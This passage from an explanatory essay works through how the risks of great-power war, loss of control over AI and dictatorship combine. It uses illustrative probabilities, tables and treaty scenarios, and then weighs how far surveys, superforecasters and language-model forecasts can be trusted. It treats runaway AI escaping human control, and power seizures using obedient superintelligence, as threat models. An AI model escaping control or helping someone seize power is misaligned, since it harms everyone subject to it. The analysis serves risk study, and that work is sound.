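A simple calculation shows how the risks fit together. The figures are invented, though they fall within the ranges above. Let *w* be the chance that a great-power war comes first, *c* the chance that people solve control in time if there is no war, and *d* the chance of dictatorship if there is no war and people have solved control. Then the chance of avoiding all three catastrophes is

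(1 − *w*) × *c* × (1 − *d*)

With *w* = 0.1, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.15, this is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.85, or 38%. The table shows what happens if better alignment research raises *c* to 0.9 and nothing else changes.

| Outcome | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| War first | 10% | 10% |
| Loss of control | 45% | 9% |
| Dictatorship | 7% | 12% |
| None of the three | 38% | 69% |

The chance of dictatorship nearly doubles even though *d* stays the same, because somebody has an obedient superintelligence in more of the possible futures. Safeguards against coups also become more valuable. Halving *d* adds about 3 points to the chance of avoiding all three when *c* is 0.5, and about 6 when it is 0.9.

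Better control could make the other two risks worse, but on these numbers it would do net harm only if it raised *d* from 15% to above 53%, or *w* from 10% to above 50%. This calculation treats the three catastrophes as equally bad. Someone who thought permanent tyranny far worse than extinction would find the trade less attractive.

### Why the three chances move together

The formula is exact as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The 2022 Metaculus essay multiplied forecasts this way. It combined a 30% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity this century, a 20% chance that AI causes such a catastrophe, and a 67% chance that an AI catastrophe of that size kills nearly everyone, which gives 4%. But people who estimate war, control and dictatorship separately usually give an overall probability for each, not one conditional on the earlier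 steps, and multiplying those can give a result that is too high or too low.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be in either of two conditions, and nobody knows which. The first pair of rows below assumes that rivalry determines every outcome. The second pair assumes that the difficulty of controlling AI does, and that easy control frightens rivals and tempts some people to seize power.

| Condition of the world | War first | Control solved | Dictatorship if solved | None of the three |
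|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little rivalry | 2% | 90% | 5% | 84% |
| Intense rivalry | 18% | 10% | 25% | 6% |
| Control is easy | 18% | 90% | 25% | 55% |
| Control is hard | 2% | 10% | 5% | 9% |

Each pair averages 10% for war, 50% for a failure of control and 15% for dictatorship, the same figures that gave 38%. But the chance of avoiding all three averages 45% in the first pair and 32% in the second.

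The first pair is probably closer to the truth, because a race leaves less time for safety and makes war more likely. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could lead states to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and that this might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for such automation. Because AI is hard to assess from outside, both sides in a crisis could believe they would win.

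The second pair also has some support. The AI Futures Project thinks a company's chief executive is less likely to take over if alignment is so hard that only a government-led slowdown can solve it, because officials would then be watching the company closely. If alignment is easy, a company could solve it without that oversight. But the same oversight might make it easier for the president to take over, so *d* may fall less than the risk from company heads.

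A treaty that worked would change all three chances. Suppose *w* = 0.2, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2 in a race, and *w* = 0.05, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1 under a treaty. The treaty then raises the chance of avoiding war, runaway AI and dictatorship from 19% to 68%. But the chance of dictatorship also rises, from about 5% to 8%, even though the treaty halves *d*, because war or runaway AI is less likely to happen first.

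### How far to trust the forecasts

Estimates vary greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a slightly modified version of the researchers' question to people at a public Harvard event about existential risk from AI. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample of any wider group. The researcher surveys are much more representative, and their leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method, partly because an earlier write-up was too terse. Even so, training neural networks gives researchers little practice at predicting coups or wars.

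Superforecasters have that practice, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolve soon. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. They may have better judgment, or superforecasters may score well because they are a small group who know each other's opinions. The best-scoring fifth of the experts, only five people, put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.24%, against 3% for experts overall.

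Agreement between forecasts can also mislead. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' question. They answered about 10%, the same as the latest survey median. Kauk thinks they were probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Human forecasters read those polls too, so another survey result of 10% may add little evidence.

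Forecasters can be tested on few AI breakthroughs, and at least one came sooner than they expected. In late 2020, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that something like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, would succeed before 2031. That is about 15% a year, assuming the same chance each year. DeepMind announced its success almost immediately. One case proves little, but a similar surprise in automated AI research would leave governments with years less time than they had planned for.

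Yearly risks are easier to compare with the limits set for other technologies. Globaia calculates that a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 equals a risk of about 1 in 2,500 per year, four times the risk of failure that regulators tolerate for an existing dam. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 per year, half the tolerated risk, although a dam failure is only a local disaster. These yearly figures for extinction are averages over 75 years. Most of the risk would probably fall in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, when the yearly risk would be many times higher.
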